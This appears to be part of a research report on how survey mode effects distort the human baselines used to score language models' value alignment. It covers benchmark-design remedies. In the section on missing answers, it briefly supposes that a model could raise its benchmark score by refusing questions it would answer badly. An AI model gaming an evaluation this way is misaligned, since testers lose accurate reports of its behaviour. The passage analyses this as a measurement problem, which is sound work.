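The studies report their results in different units, so their figures must be converted before they can be compared. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* uses the difference in shares when the answer options have no order. For ordered scales, it divides the difference in average position by the length of the scale. A gap of 0.117 therefore means about 12 percentage points for unordered options, or about 12% of the scale's length for ordered ones.

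Li and colleagues give option i of N a weight of i / N. On a two-option question the weights are 0.5 and 1, so their measure is half the difference in shares. Multiplying it by N / (N − 1) makes it comparable with the other study's measure. A shift of 0.059 in their original measure then corresponds to 12% of the scale with two options, 8% with four and 7% with ten.

| Measurement | As reported | Share of the full scale | Compared with |
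|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 20 questions at once (Salecha and colleagues) | 0.82 points out of a possible 4 | about 20% | The same model, one question at a time |
| Three models (*Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*) | 0.117 to 0.224 | 12 to 22% | ANES respondents |
| Average over models, social desirability (Li and colleagues) | 0.059 | 7 to 12%, depending on the number of options | Respondents to several surveys |
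| Phone against web, Pew's 2014 experiment | median gap of 5 points | 5%, in either direction | People in the other survey mode |

A typical mode effect is smaller than the average amount by which models exceed the human baseline, but it is still too large to ignore. If a model scores 12 points above the baseline and interviewers inflated that baseline by five points, the true excess is 17 points. On questions about discrimination against minorities, where Pew found mode effects of 10 to 14 points, the baseline error could be as large as the measured excess.

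The amount of that error in a baseline depends on the share of respondents who talked to an interviewer. In the 2024 ANES, about 19% did, so a mode effect of 10 points would shift that baseline by only about two points. In countries where the World Values Survey interviewed everyone face to face, nearly all of the effect would remain. Li and colleagues pool several surveys, so their average mixes baselines with quite different errors.

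The silicon sampling study allows a crude check, because it also tested GPT-4.1-mini on World Values Survey data from the Netherlands (web), Germany (face to face) and Great Britain (mixed). If interviewers had inflated the socially approved answers, the measured gap should be smallest in Germany, other things being equal. Instead, Germany had the largest average gap on the eight questions with an approved answer, at 0.12, compared with 0.10 for the Netherlands and 0.09 for Great Britain. But with only three countries and eight questions, real national differences could easily hide a mode effect of five points.

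### Prompt noise can be larger, but averaging reduces it

Changing the prompt can shift a model's answers more than changing the survey mode shifts people's. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) placed models on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which uses ten survey questions to arrange countries along two axes, from survival to self-expression values and from traditional to secular values. They asked 12 models each question with 30 versions of the instructions, in a neutral, friendly or combative tone, and repeated one version ten times to measure random variation.

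For each model and question, the noise ratio was the sum of the standard deviations across repeats and across prompts, divided by the spread between models. It exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases, so in those cases the noise was larger than the differences the test was meant to detect. Adding the two standard deviations slightly exaggerates the noise, so some borderline cases may be acceptable. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved one small Qwen model by only 0.1.

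Earlier studies point the same way:

- *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) tested nine models and found that all of them changed their answers after edits that make no difference to people.
- *The Generation Gap* (2024) put World Values Survey questions to models in eight wordings and got inconsistent answers on 56.3% of them. The disagreements were often small, since on 95.5% of the questions more than half the answers fell on one option or its neighbours.
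- Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, ran more than 167,000 simulated interviews with nine models. Every model favoured the last option in the list.

People tend to favour the last option when they hear a list, so a model that also favours the last option could match a phone baseline better than a web baseline for a reason unrelated to values.

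Noise from prompts and error in the baseline differ in what more testing can do about them. Write e for the shift that a particular prompt causes:

measured gap = true gap − b + e

If e varies randomly between prompts with standard deviation σ, its average over k prompts has a standard deviation of σ / √k. Nguyen and Ahmad found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers about homosexuality had a standard deviation across prompts of 1.23 on a 1-to-10 scale, or about 14% of its range. The table compares that noise with a fixed baseline error of 5%.

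| Prompts averaged | Remaining prompt noise | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 5% |
| 8 | 5% | 5% |
| 30 | 2.5% | 5% |

The noise is nearly three times as large as the baseline error with one prompt, but half as large with 30. Using more prompts can therefore make the score more precise without correcting the baseline error.

The effects of real prompts don't average out as neatly as this calculation assumes. In Nguyen and Ahmad's tests, both the friendly and the combative tone pushed models on average towards self-expression and secular values. Averaging over those prompts would keep that shared push, and a different set of prompts might give a different result. A tester can easily write more prompts, but asking the model more questions can't reveal what people held back from an interviewer several years ago.

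When a tester compares two models by subtracting one signed gap from the other, an error in the shared human baseline cancels, but prompt noise remains because the same wording affects each model differently.

### When survey answers become training data

If a developer trains a model on the survey answers instead of only scoring it against them, b changes the model as well as its score. A model that learns the baseline perfectly gives the approved answer a share h + b of the time, so its measured gap is zero and its true gap is b. Using alignment scores to choose between versions of a model can cause a milder form of this error, even without training on survey data. With the interview baseline in the earlier example, the developer would release model B, which is eight points above what people say on a web form, and reject model A, which is two points below.

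The change may extend beyond survey questions. In *Survey-to-Behavior*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained open models to answer questions about values in a chosen way. Afterwards, the models also judged moral dilemmas from Reddit differently and behaved differently in text-based adventure games. A later version, *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025), trains models on 594 short descriptions of ten basic values, such as security, tradition and benevolence, and bases its survey questions on the same descriptions.

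These studies show that a small set of survey-style answers can change what a model does elsewhere, but not how much harm a distorted baseline would cause. The researchers set out to change particular values, whereas a mode effect might change the target answer by five points on a few questions. A direct test would be to train one model on interview answers and another on web answers to the same questions, then compare their behaviour. None of these studies did that.

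Libovický cites research by Adilazuarda and colleagues in which training models on World Values Survey answers made their portrayals of different cultures more alike and damaged their factual knowledge. If interviewers push respondents in many countries towards similar polite answers, the survey data could add to that uniformity, though the research does not test this.

Simulated answers could add further error. Li and colleagues warn that models trained on synthetic survey data would inherit the shift in it, and Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė worry about researchers publishing simulated answers as equivalent to human ones. Later models might then learn from those answers, and the human baseline itself would include them.

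How far this could go depends on the mixture. Suppose each new model adds an excess c to whatever baseline it learns from, and simulated answers make up a share s of the next baseline, with the rest coming from new human surveys that have the usual error b. After many rounds, the total error settles at

b + sc / (1 − s)

With b = 0.06 and c = 0.05, the error levels off at about 0.07 when s = 0.2 and at 0.11 when s = 0.5. If simulated answers replaced human ones entirely, the error would grow by 0.05 in every round until nearly everyone in the data gave the approved answer. A researcher comparing the newest model with the newest baseline would measure the same gap of 0.05 in each round and would not see the error growing.

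## Which answer, if any, a model should be aligned to

In the formulas above, b is an error because the correct answer is defined as the one people would give unobserved. That definition makes sense when the task is to predict a secret ballot. It is less obvious that a model's own answers should match people's unobserved answers, and some philosophers doubt that a model's answers should match survey answers at all.

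Ruth, an invented respondent, tells a phone interviewer that her country's growing immigrant population is a change for the better. A month later she ticks "change for the worse" on a web form, although nothing relevant has happened in between. Pew's two surveys suggest that people like her exist, since "change for the worse" was 15 points less common by phone than online, but nobody answered in both modes. A developer could align a model with either of Ruth's answers, with what she would say after thinking it over, with how she treats immigrants, or with a standard that doesn't come from her opinions.

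### The private answer

The economist Timur Kuran supplied the usual terms for the gap between Ruth's answers. In his 1995 book, quoted in Econlib's *the prevalence of preference falsification*, he describes a private preference as what someone would express without social pressure, and a public preference as what they convey to others. Preference falsification means choosing a public preference that differs from the private one.

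Someone who studies only public preferences can misjudge a whole country. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) argues that a government most people privately hate can look popular because nobody wants to be the first to oppose it. In September 1977, a CIA study found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, but his monarchy fell 16 months later. A model trained on what Iranians said in public that autumn would probably have made the same mistake.

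Kuran's model gives each person a private position x and a public position y, both between 0 and 1. People choose the y that gives them the most satisfaction:

V(y) = R(y) + N(1 − |x − y|)

R is the benefit to their reputation, which grows with the share of other people on the same side. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which shrinks as y moves away from x. Kuran wrote the model to explain support for governments, but a simplified version fits Ruth. Let 0 stand for "worse" and 1 for "better", and let S be the share of people she expects to say "better". If honesty has twice the weight of reputation, saying "worse" is worth (1 − S) + 2(1 − x), and saying "better" is worth S + 2x. If x is 0.4, Ruth privately leans slightly towards "worse".

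| Share Ruth expects to say "better" | Value of saying "worse" | Value of saying "better" | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.6 | 1.4 | Worse |
| 80% | 1.4 | 1.6 | Better |

The two rows differ only in her guess about other people. On an anonymous form the reputation terms disappear, leaving 1.2 for "worse" and 0.8 for "better", so her answer depends only on x. Someone with a firm conviction (x = 0.1) would say "worse" in every case. Public answers are therefore least informative about people with mild views, and there may be many of them.

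In his New Republic review of Kuran's *Private Truths, Public Lies*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that private views come from society too. Ruth may have picked up "worse" from her family or from television, and if so, it is no more purely her own than the answer she gave the interviewer. Kuran partly agrees. He thinks people who keep hearing that their opinion is offensive may eventually drop it, and that an idea nobody dares to express can disappear within a few generations.

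Sunstein argues that the public answer is sometimes the more authentic one. Some racists are ashamed of their racism, and what they say in public may be closer to what they think is right. He also thinks we have to judge social pressure partly by what it suppresses. Few people would regret the pressure not to defend Hitler, whereas the pressure not to criticise communism in Eastern Europe silenced reasonable judgements.

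Supporters of the private answer can accept that no opinion is free of social influence. Their argument requires only that the form removes one influence, the wish to please or placate the person asking, and so gives a better picture of Ruth's present view. That is a good reason to use private answers to describe people, but it doesn't show that a model should repeat them, because a sincere view can still be wrong.

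### The public answer

Ruth knew that another person would hear her say "better", which may count in the answer's favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) describes John Stuart Mill's similar argument for open voting. Mill held that voters owe an account of their choices to everyone affected, including people who have no vote, such as women in his day or foreign residents, the subject of Ruth's answer, today.

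Speaking in public may also improve what people say. The political theorist Jon Elster calls this "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". Speakers first drop arguments that sound selfish, because an audience would disapprove. Once they have committed to a principle, they find it awkward to abandon when it no longer suits them, and they may come to believe it. Robert Goodin's more charitable explanation is that having to state reasons reminds people of principles they already hold.

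Goodin also explains why a decision-maker might ignore some sincere wishes. Goodin (2010) begins his essay *Laundering preferences*, first published in 1986, with a problem for utilitarianism. If only the satisfaction of wants matters, a sadist's pleasure counts in the same way as a starving person's relief at being fed. In *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, Goodin observes that people launder their own preferences by holding some back when they take part in collective decisions. He thinks this justifies public authorities in responding only to certain kinds of preference.

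People may accept such filtering as a bargain, in which others ignore my spiteful wishes about them and I ignore theirs about me. Goodin admits that a bargain can't explain why majorities tolerate rules protecting minorities whose restraint they will never need, and he concludes that people in those majorities must have absorbed a moral principle. Immigrants are often such a minority. If Ruth has absorbed such a principle, "better" may express it, while "worse" expresses an irritation she would not want anyone to act on.

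The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of norms offers another argument for the public answer. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), she argues that people follow a social norm on two conditions: they expect enough others to follow it, and they believe enough others think they should. A norm against disparaging immigrants can therefore be real even if many people would drop it in private. On this view, Ruth's answer to the interviewer is evidence about her community's rules, and there is good reason to teach those rules to a system that talks to strangers.

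However, a survey interview is a poor example of public debate. Elster's and Goodin's explanations both depend on people stating arguments, but Ruth just picks one of the options the interviewer reads out, without giving a reason. There is also evidence against Elster's prediction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nina Eliasoph found that activists talked about justice and the common good in private but used more self-interested arguments in public, and Daniel Naurin found a similar pattern among industry lobbyists in the European Union.

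Mill supported open voting only where nobody could easily coerce voters, and thought that a secret ballot might otherwise be the lesser evil. Public answers are weak evidence of respondents' principles when respondents fear that the interviewer works for the government, as many Afrobarometer respondents may have.

Public answers can also rest on a mistake about what other people think. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) asked 500 married men in Riyadh, aged 18 to 35, whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, and 87% said yes in an anonymous online survey. The men took part in groups of 30 from the same area. Roughly three-quarters of them underestimated how many others in their group had agreed, even though each man typically knew about half of his group and had a financial incentive to guess correctly.

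The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure for their group. All the men then chose between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. In a separate experiment, a Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a choice between working from home and a better-paid version of the same job outside the home. A random subset of them first heard that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home.

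| Outcome | Without the information | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Husband signs his wife up for the job service | 23% | 32% |
| Wife has applied for a job outside the home (3 to 5 months later) | 6% | 16% |
| Wife has had an interview for such a job (3 to 5 months later) | 1% | 6% |
| Female jobseeker chooses the job outside the home | 18% | 33% |

The experiments were too small to show whether more of the men's wives got jobs, but the results suggest that families were partly following a norm that most of the men didn't privately support. In Kuran's formula, S was wrong. If Ruth says "better" because she overestimates how many people would disapprove of "worse", her public answer misrepresents her community's views as well as her own.

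The men in the Saudi study misjudged one another's beliefs, but the study doesn't show that they lied to interviewers. In the national survey, a list experiment put support at 80%, almost the same as the 82% who agreed when asked directly. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of male and female students in Riyadh, largely replicated the finding about misjudged beliefs but found markedly different patterns on three questions about how women's work affects the family. People may therefore misjudge the norm on one question but not on a closely related one.

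A defender of the public answer could respond by telling people what others privately think before asking them in public. If people still gave the same answer, there would be more reason to treat it as the community's norm. But the survey would then be measuring something closer to an informed opinion.

### The considered answer

Ruth probably spent a few seconds on each of her answers. The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling to find out what people would think if they had more time and better information. Organisers recruit a random sample of people, send them balanced briefing material, and bring them together to discuss the issues in moderated groups and question experts. Participants fill in the same questionnaire before and after.

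In 2019, Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 American voters to Texas to discuss immigration and other topics at an event called America in One Room. Beforehand, 79% of the Republican participants said that undocumented immigrants should have to return to their home countries before applying to live and work legally in the United States. By the end, 40% did. This 39-point drop is far larger than the 15-point gap between Pew's phone and main surveys, although the questions differ and the drop applies only to Republicans.

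The argument for this kind of answer is that some opinions rest on mistakes. Ruth might tick "worse" because she believes that immigrants commit most of the crime in her town, and change her mind when she sees the figures. Her answer to the interviewer might depend just as much on a mistake. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020), a survey of possible targets by a philosopher at DeepMind, includes what people would want if they were rational and informed. Gabriel agrees that this target would avoid many errors.

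But he points out that it also requires a filter on the preferences people actually have, and someone has to design that filter. In a deliberative poll, the organisers choose the briefing material and the experts. Information alone can't rule out harmful aims, because a well-informed person can still want to hurt others. Participants also spend days in a room with strangers. Even if they complete the final questionnaire in private, they may have moved towards views the group approves of, and Elster's theory predicts that some will come to believe them.

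Organisers could test these worries by giving different groups different briefing material or by questioning participants again months later. Few people outside the event hold the opinions that participants reach through deliberation, so a model that gave the 40% figure would badly mispredict an ordinary poll of Republicans. This need not matter if the aim is to advise people, since better-informed opinions may be useful because most people haven't formed them yet. Bringing hundreds of people together for several days is also expensive, so deliberative polls are unlikely to replace the World Values Survey, which asks many questions in dozens of countries.

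Ruth may have had no settled view before either survey. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct preferences from their reasons and values rather than recalling ones they already hold. If so, talking to an interviewer led Ruth to weigh different reasons than filling in the form did, and she would consider more reasons if she deliberated. Her considered answer might then deserve more weight than her quick ones, even though it wouldn't be a "real" opinion she had held all along.

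### What people do

Ruth might tell a form that immigration is a change for the worse but spend her Saturdays teaching refugees to read, or she might praise immigration to an interviewer but refuse to rent her spare room to a foreigner. Economists call preferences inferred from people's choices "revealed preferences". Saying something is easier than acting on it, so conduct can look like better evidence of what someone cares about, and location data and diaries have cast doubt on what people say about their churchgoing. Gabriel adds that behaviour is also practical to use, because an AI system can observe it and respond as events unfold.

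Social pressure affects behavior too. Kuran (1990), in *Private and Public Preferences*, describes someone who joins a riot against the government. Joining shows that the person would rather riot than not, but perhaps only because staying out seemed dangerous. In a 2018 national survey of young married Saudi men by Bursztyn and colleagues, only 4% had a wife working outside the home. Someone inferring the men's opinions from that figure would have concluded that very few supported women working outside the home, when most did. However, there are many reasons besides social pressure why a wife might not have such a job.

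Gabriel lists further problems:

- Many different sets of goals can explain the same behaviour, so an observer has to make debatable assumptions about how rational people are.
- People reveal preferences only in situations they actually face. If Ruth has never had an immigrant neighbour, her conduct shows little about how she would treat one.
- Some choices harm the person who makes them, for instance because of addiction.
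- Some preferences concern how other people live, and satisfying them could restrict those people's freedom.
- People who have had few opportunities may learn to want less than they deserve.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for alignment. Its example is clicking on a link, which may not benefit people or reflect their values. Ruth may click on every alarming story about immigration and wish she didn't.

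Conduct works better as a check on statements, particularly when a choice requires people to give something up and others can't see it. A secret vote on immigration would be better evidence of Ruth's private view than a poster in her window. The sign-ups in Riyadh are also useful evidence because the men had to give up a gift card.

Models can show a similar gap between the values they state and the actions they choose. In a bachelor's thesis, *Exploring the value-action gap*, Lakerveld (2026) asked open models how strongly they agreed with a value in a moral dilemma, and separately which of six actions they would take. "Strongly agree" was the most common statement (35.8%), but the most common choice was an action that only mildly fitted the value (32.1%). The models picked actions from a list, so this isn't evidence of what they would do as agents. But it suggests that a model that matches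 Ruth's survey answer may not make the choices that seem to follow from it.

### No survey answer

So far we have only facts about Ruth, and Gabriel argues that such facts can't settle what a model ought to do. People can be mistaken in their choices and beliefs, so no amount of human data is enough to make an AI system ethical. Even if every adult in Ruth's country ticked "worse" in complete privacy, that wouldn't settle how a model should talk about immigrants.

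Gabriel compares six possible targets: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. He favours principles that combine several of them, leaving people free to direct an AI system within moral limits. Because people will go on disagreeing about morality, he thinks that the main task is to find principles they can accept as fair, and he discusses three ways to do it:

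- Look for principles that people already support for different reasons, such as human rights.
- Ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or place in society. Ruth would have to allow for the possibility that she was an immigrant.
- Let people decide through voting and public discussion.

He also warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, since earlier societies accepted serious injustices and ours may be doing the same.

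Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with the standards of its social role, as negotiated by the people affected. For a general-purpose assistant, these would be the standards of a good assistant. Such an assistant might help Ruth understand the evidence on immigration without telling her what she wants to hear, and neither of her survey answers would determine its reply.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) treats preferences as stand-ins for values, norms and reasons. It suggests that paid raters who compare a model's replies are judging whether the replies meet certain standards, and may not be reporting what they or the eventual users want. It also points out that a developer collects these judgements once, while users and the world keep changing. Survey answers go out of date in the same way.

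*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to guide anyone. It proposes defining values as the criteria people use in making choices, excluding those that are only a means to something else. Researchers can then ask about actual choices. They might ask Ruth what she pays attention to when newcomers move into her street, and she might mention whether people help one another and whether the school has enough places. Both "better" and "worse" could follow from those criteria, depending on which came to mind first.

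Another objection is that developers who don't take their standards from the public may impose their own. Gabriel accepts that, in practice, an AI system has to follow somebody's beliefs about value, and all the fair procedures he describes except the thought experiment depend on what real people accept. Researchers therefore still have to ask people, so the survey mode still matters. Ruth might tell an interviewer that an assistant should always speak respectfully of immigrants, but reject that rule on a form.

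The reply is that people who disagree about immigration can still agree on how an assistant should discuss it, each for their own reasons. In the consultations described earlier, AI companies asked questions of this kind. Such agreement can be shallow, though. Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of AI principles, which found broad support for values such as justice and fairness but substantial disagreement about what they meant. Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were under-represented. A simple experiment could settle whether answers about rules for AI depend less on survey mode than answers about immigration do.

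This position is the most convincing on what a model should say in its own voice. The other four describe people in different ways, and each needs a further argument for why a model should follow the description. But rejecting survey answers as a target doesn't help a researcher choose a baseline for simulating or predicting those answers.

### Choosing the target by task

One option is to choose the baseline according to the model's task. A model that forecasts a poll should match answers collected in that poll's mode, one that simulates private conduct should match answers given in private, and one that gives advice should match neither.

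The rule works well for forecasts because they can be compared with a survey result. If a model is asked what share of Americans would call the growing immigrant population a change for the worse, the correct answer is about 23% for Pew's phone survey and 38% for its main survey, and 30% would be wrong for both. The question "What do Americans think about immigration?" does not specify a survey mode. Forecasting prompts worked best for most of the models that Wedgwood and colleagues tested, although questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult. Because their human data came mostly from face-to-face interviews, the results show how well models predict what people tell an interviewer.

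Private answers are a sensible guide to a secret ballot, where nobody sees the choice. But much of what people do is visible to others, such as hiring an immigrant or speaking at a residents' meeting, and there they also consider what others will think. In the Saudi experiment, learning the group's true opinion raised sign-ups from 21% to about 33% among men who had underestimated support. It made no difference to the other men, 31% of whom signed up either way. To reproduce this difference, a simulation would need the men's beliefs about one another as well as their private answers, and value surveys often don't ask about those beliefs.

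Advice also depends on survey data more than the rule suggests. Suppose Ruth asks an assistant whether she should speak against a planned refugee hostel. A poll can't settle that, but she may also want to know how her neighbours would react. Public answers are a better guide to what they would say at a meeting, and private answers are a better guide to how they would vote. If the assistant gave only the public figure, Ruth could misjudge her neighbours' views, and the Saudi results suggest that people act on such misjudgements. An honest reply would give both figures, if they exist, and explain why they differ.

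A harder problem is that the same model usually does all these jobs, and users don't say which one they want. Someone who asks what people think may want a statistic or permission to agree. Training on one task can also affect another, as in the experiments where models trained on survey-style answers later judged moral dilemmas differently. The task-based rule therefore works well for choosing a scoring baseline but is less reliable for training a single general-purpose model.

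### Public speaker or private confidant

An assistant can seem like a confidant. Ruth talks to it alone and may admit things to it that she wouldn't tell an interviewer. One could argue that it should be equally candid and leave out the polite phrases people use with strangers.

But the assistant also has similar conversations with a very large number of other people, including immigrants, and any of them can publish its replies. When a friend tells Ruth in private that immigration has been bad for the town, only she hears it, but if an assistant said this by default, its developer would in effect be addressing the whole country. Mill's demand that people answer to those affected would then apply to the developer with some force.

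An assistant could keep what Ruth says confidential and still give only replies that its developer would be prepared to defend openly. Doctors already work this way. Patients tell them things in confidence that they would never say in public, but a doctor's advice still has to meet professional standards, and the doctor should be willing to defend it before colleagues. This approach fits the proposal by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that alignment should depend on a system's role.

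It also rules out telling each user what that user seems to want to hear. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant proposed that a political principle is unjust if it would fail once made public. If a developer announced that its assistant praised immigration to people who favour it and criticised it to people who don't, the announcement would destroy the trust that such flattery depends on. Kant's test isn't decisive, because a police raid would also fail if the police announced it in advance, and that doesn't make the raid unjust. Here, though, the secrecy would deceive the assistant's own users.

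Defending replies in public does harm if it makes an assistant evasive. Sunstein warns that people lose the chance to test their opinions when they can't express them honestly. Ruth should be able to say "worse" and get a serious reply that includes any downsides of immigration supported by evidence. An assistant that answered only with polite phrases would repeat a fault of survey interviews.

### Where the positions part

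Some of the disagreement is about facts that researchers could check. The table lists experiments and data that would help.

| Point of disagreement | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|
| Which of her two answers would Ruth stand by? | Ask the same people in both modes, show them any difference, and let them explain it in private. |
| Does an interviewer make people reflect or make them conform? | Vary the interviewer's apparent views, and ask some respondents for reasons. |
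| Do public answers reflect what a community really accepts? | Measure what people think others believe, correct their mistakes, and ask the question again. |
| Does deliberation improve opinions or replace one pressure with another? | Repeat the same event with different briefing material, and question participants again months later. |
| Which answer best predicts conduct? | Link interview and web answers to later behaviour, separating acts that others can see from those they can't. |

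Existing studies offer some evidence on the second point. If an interviewer mainly prompted people to reflect, answers should move in much the same direction whoever asked the question. But in the earlier Cairo results, answers depended on whether the interviewer wore a headscarf, and in the Afrobarometer interviews they depended on the interviewer's gender. People seem to have been adjusting to the listener more than reflecting, at least on religion and women's leadership. Researchers would have to run the same test on immigration, with interviewers whose background or accent varied, before drawing that conclusion about Ruth.

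No survey can settle Gabriel's disagreement with the other positions, because it is about whether a model ought to follow public opinion. But researchers can test part of his proposal. He says that fair principles should be stable, meaning that people continue to endorse them after seeing them in practice. A developer could publish the rules its assistant follows on immigration, let people with opposing views use it for several months, and then ask them, both in an interview and on a form, whether they still accept those rules.

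## What benchmark builders can correct

Once benchmark builders have decided which human answer a model should match, they can bring the baseline closer to that answer, or at least show how far off it may be. The table lists seven steps in the order a builder would take them.

| Step | Data it needs | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State what the baseline represents | The benchmark's purpose | One purpose suits all the questions | Readers use the score for something else |
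| 2. Record how people answered | Survey documentation and data files | The documentation is right | Official lists of survey modes conflict |
| 3. Sort questions by mode sensitivity | Experiments or bridge studies | Sensitivity is similar in the new population | Untested questions pass as safe |
| 4. Compare countries within one mode | Several countries surveyed the same way | Interviewers influence answers equally everywhere | Their influence varies by country |
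| 5. Keep or bound missing answers | Counts of "don't know", refusals and skips | Nothing about the missing people, if the builder uses bounds | The bounds are too wide to be useful |
| 6. Adjust statistically | Answers in both modes, plus respondents' traits | Those traits explain who answered in which mode | A selection effect passes for a mode effect |
| 7. Report a range | Outside estimates of the mode effect | The true shift lies within the range | The range is too narrow |

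### Defining and documenting the baseline

"US public opinion" is too vague a label for a baseline because it doesn't specify whether the baseline represents what people told an interviewer or what they would say in private. Pew's phone survey directly measures what US adults told phone interviewers in 2023-24, so a builder who wants that baseline should leave any mode effect in. The builder has an error to correct only if the baseline is meant to represent what US adults would say in private.

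Subtracting a mode effect can remove evidence of a real social norm. Suppose 80% of people tell an interviewer that they would welcome neighbours of another religion, and 70% say so on a form. The extra ten points are an error if the benchmark measures private opinion, but they belong in the result if it measures what a community considers acceptable to say. In the second case, a model trained on the "corrected" figure would learn that the community is less courteous than it is. Where both figures exist, a builder can avoid this problem by publishing both, clearly labelled.

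The builder then records, for every question in every country, the survey mode, the dates, the interviewer's gender (if known) and the treatment of missing answers. One entry for a whole survey isn't enough, because interviewers often hand respondents a computer or a booklet for the most sensitive questions. Tomova, Silverwood and colleagues (2025), in *How can the use of different modes of survey data collection introduce bias?*, note that an interviewer's presence may influence even the answers people enter themselves, so "self-completed with an interviewer in the room" should have its own code. The record should also name its source document, because the World Values Survey's own documents disagree about some countries.

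Missing answers can change who counts as a member of a group. In Pew Research Center's bridge study, the share of people who neither identified with nor leaned towards a US party was 14 percentage points higher by phone than in the main survey. "Democrat" and "Republican" baselines from a phone survey would therefore cover a smaller part of the population.

### Sorting questions and countries

Builders of American benchmarks can start with Pew's green, yellow and red classes and the General Social Survey's list of mode-sensitive variables. These lists are better than intuition because survey mode affects answers to questions that few builders would have marked as sensitive. NORC found that people expressed more confidence in medicine, education and Congress face to face than on the web, and that web respondents favoured one end of the scale on several questions about government spending.

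After sorting the questions, the builder reports scores with and without the sensitive ones. The table shows why both scores matter, using two invented models and a benchmark of 144 questions.

| | 124 other questions | 20 sensitive questions | All 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.836 |
| Model B | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.840 |

Model B leads on the full benchmark, and model A leads without the sensitive questions. Model A may misrepresent people's views on religion and sexual morality, or the baseline for those questions may be wrong. A builder who published only the score without the sensitive questions would hide a possible weakness in model A, so it is better to publish all three columns.

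Merging answer options can make a question less sensitive to survey mode. In Pew's bridge study, the share saying abortion should be legal in all cases was three points lower by phone, and the share saying "legal in most cases" was five points higher. The combined share differed by only two points between modes. But a benchmark that merges the two answers can no longer measure whether a model captures how strongly people hold their views.

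A builder comparing countries can limit the ranking to those surveyed in the same mode. Wave 7 of the World Values Survey used only face-to-face interviews in 56 countries, and the rest could go in a separate table. Another survey can sometimes fill a gap. For example, the European Values Study's face-to-face interviews in Britain could replace the mixed-mode British answers on questions that both surveys asked, although the interviews are four years older.

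Even within one survey mode, interviewers may influence people more in some countries than in others. Builders could check this with the European Social Survey's current round. For each country that uses both interviews and self-completion, they could make a separate baseline from each mode, then see whether a model still matches the same countries best and worst.

### Keeping missing answers

If a share a of respondents approve of something and a share d give no answer, the share who approve is between a and a + d, whatever the people who didn't answer think. In Pew's phone survey, 67% said that society should accept homosexuality and 10% gave no answer, so the bounds are 67% and 77%. In the main survey they are 67% and 70%. A model at 72% is within the phone survey's bounds but above the main survey's. The bounds don't account for people who gave an answer they didn't believe.

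Alternatively, the builder can keep "no answer" as an option, which makes the score more sensitive to survey mode. Suppose a model exactly reproduces the answers to Pew's main survey on homosexuality, and a tester compares it with the phone survey. Its Jensen-Shannon score is 0.95 if the tester drops missing answers and rescales the rest, but 0.87 with "no answer" as a third option. The lower score correctly shows that the two sets of answers differ more than the rescaled ones suggest, but it also penalises the model for not declining to answer as often as people who spoke to an interviewer.

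The Wasserstein score requires ordered answer options, and "don't know" has no natural place on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". A builder who uses that score can calculate it from the remaining answers and report the difference in missing answers separately.

Models refuse questions too. In the tests by Nguyen and Ahmad, Llama 3.1-8B declined to rate homosexuality or abortion under any of their prompts, and AceGPT-7B declined a question about national pride. If a tester drops refused questions, each model's average covers a different set of questions, and a model could raise its score by refusing those it would have done badly on. The report should give each model's refusal rate and compare models on the questions they all answered. A model's refusal probably reflects its training, so a tester shouldn't treat it like a person's "don't know".

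### Adjusting the answers statistically

Statistical adjustments estimate what people would have said in a chosen reference mode. *How Hard Is it to Remove Mode Effects in Multimode Surveys* (Jans, ZuWallack and colleagues) recommends choosing that mode to suit the goal: a self-administered one to remove the interviewer's influence, or the survey's old mode to keep a trend comparable.

The choice of which survey mode to adjust to can change the result considerably. *Handling survey mode effects* (Silverwood, Wright and colleagues, 2025) includes a Dutch health survey in which 78.5% of web respondents called their health good or very good. Adjusting the responses to match face-to-face interviews raised the figure to 85.3%, while adjusting them to a point midway between the modes raised it to 81.9%. The statisticians could not determine by calculation which of the three figures was right.

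#### Regression and imputation

Regression is the simplest method. Write m = 1 for people who answered by phone and m = 0 for those who used the web, and let x stand for traits such as age and sex:

answer = βx + γm + ε

β measures how the traits relate to the answer, γ is the estimated mode effect, and ε is everything else. The researcher subtracts γ from each phone respondent's answer. That works for a count or a scale, but not for a yes or no. For those questions, logistic regression predicts each person's chance of saying yes on the web, and the average of these predictions becomes the new estimate. It replaces web respondents' answers with predictions as well, and if the traits predict the answer poorly, it pulls every group towards the overall average.

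Multiple imputation treats the phone answers as missing. The researcher fills them in several times using a model built from web respondents' answers, with some random variation each time, and then combines the results. The variation between versions shows part of the uncertainty in the combined result. The drawback is that the method discards what phone respondents actually said.

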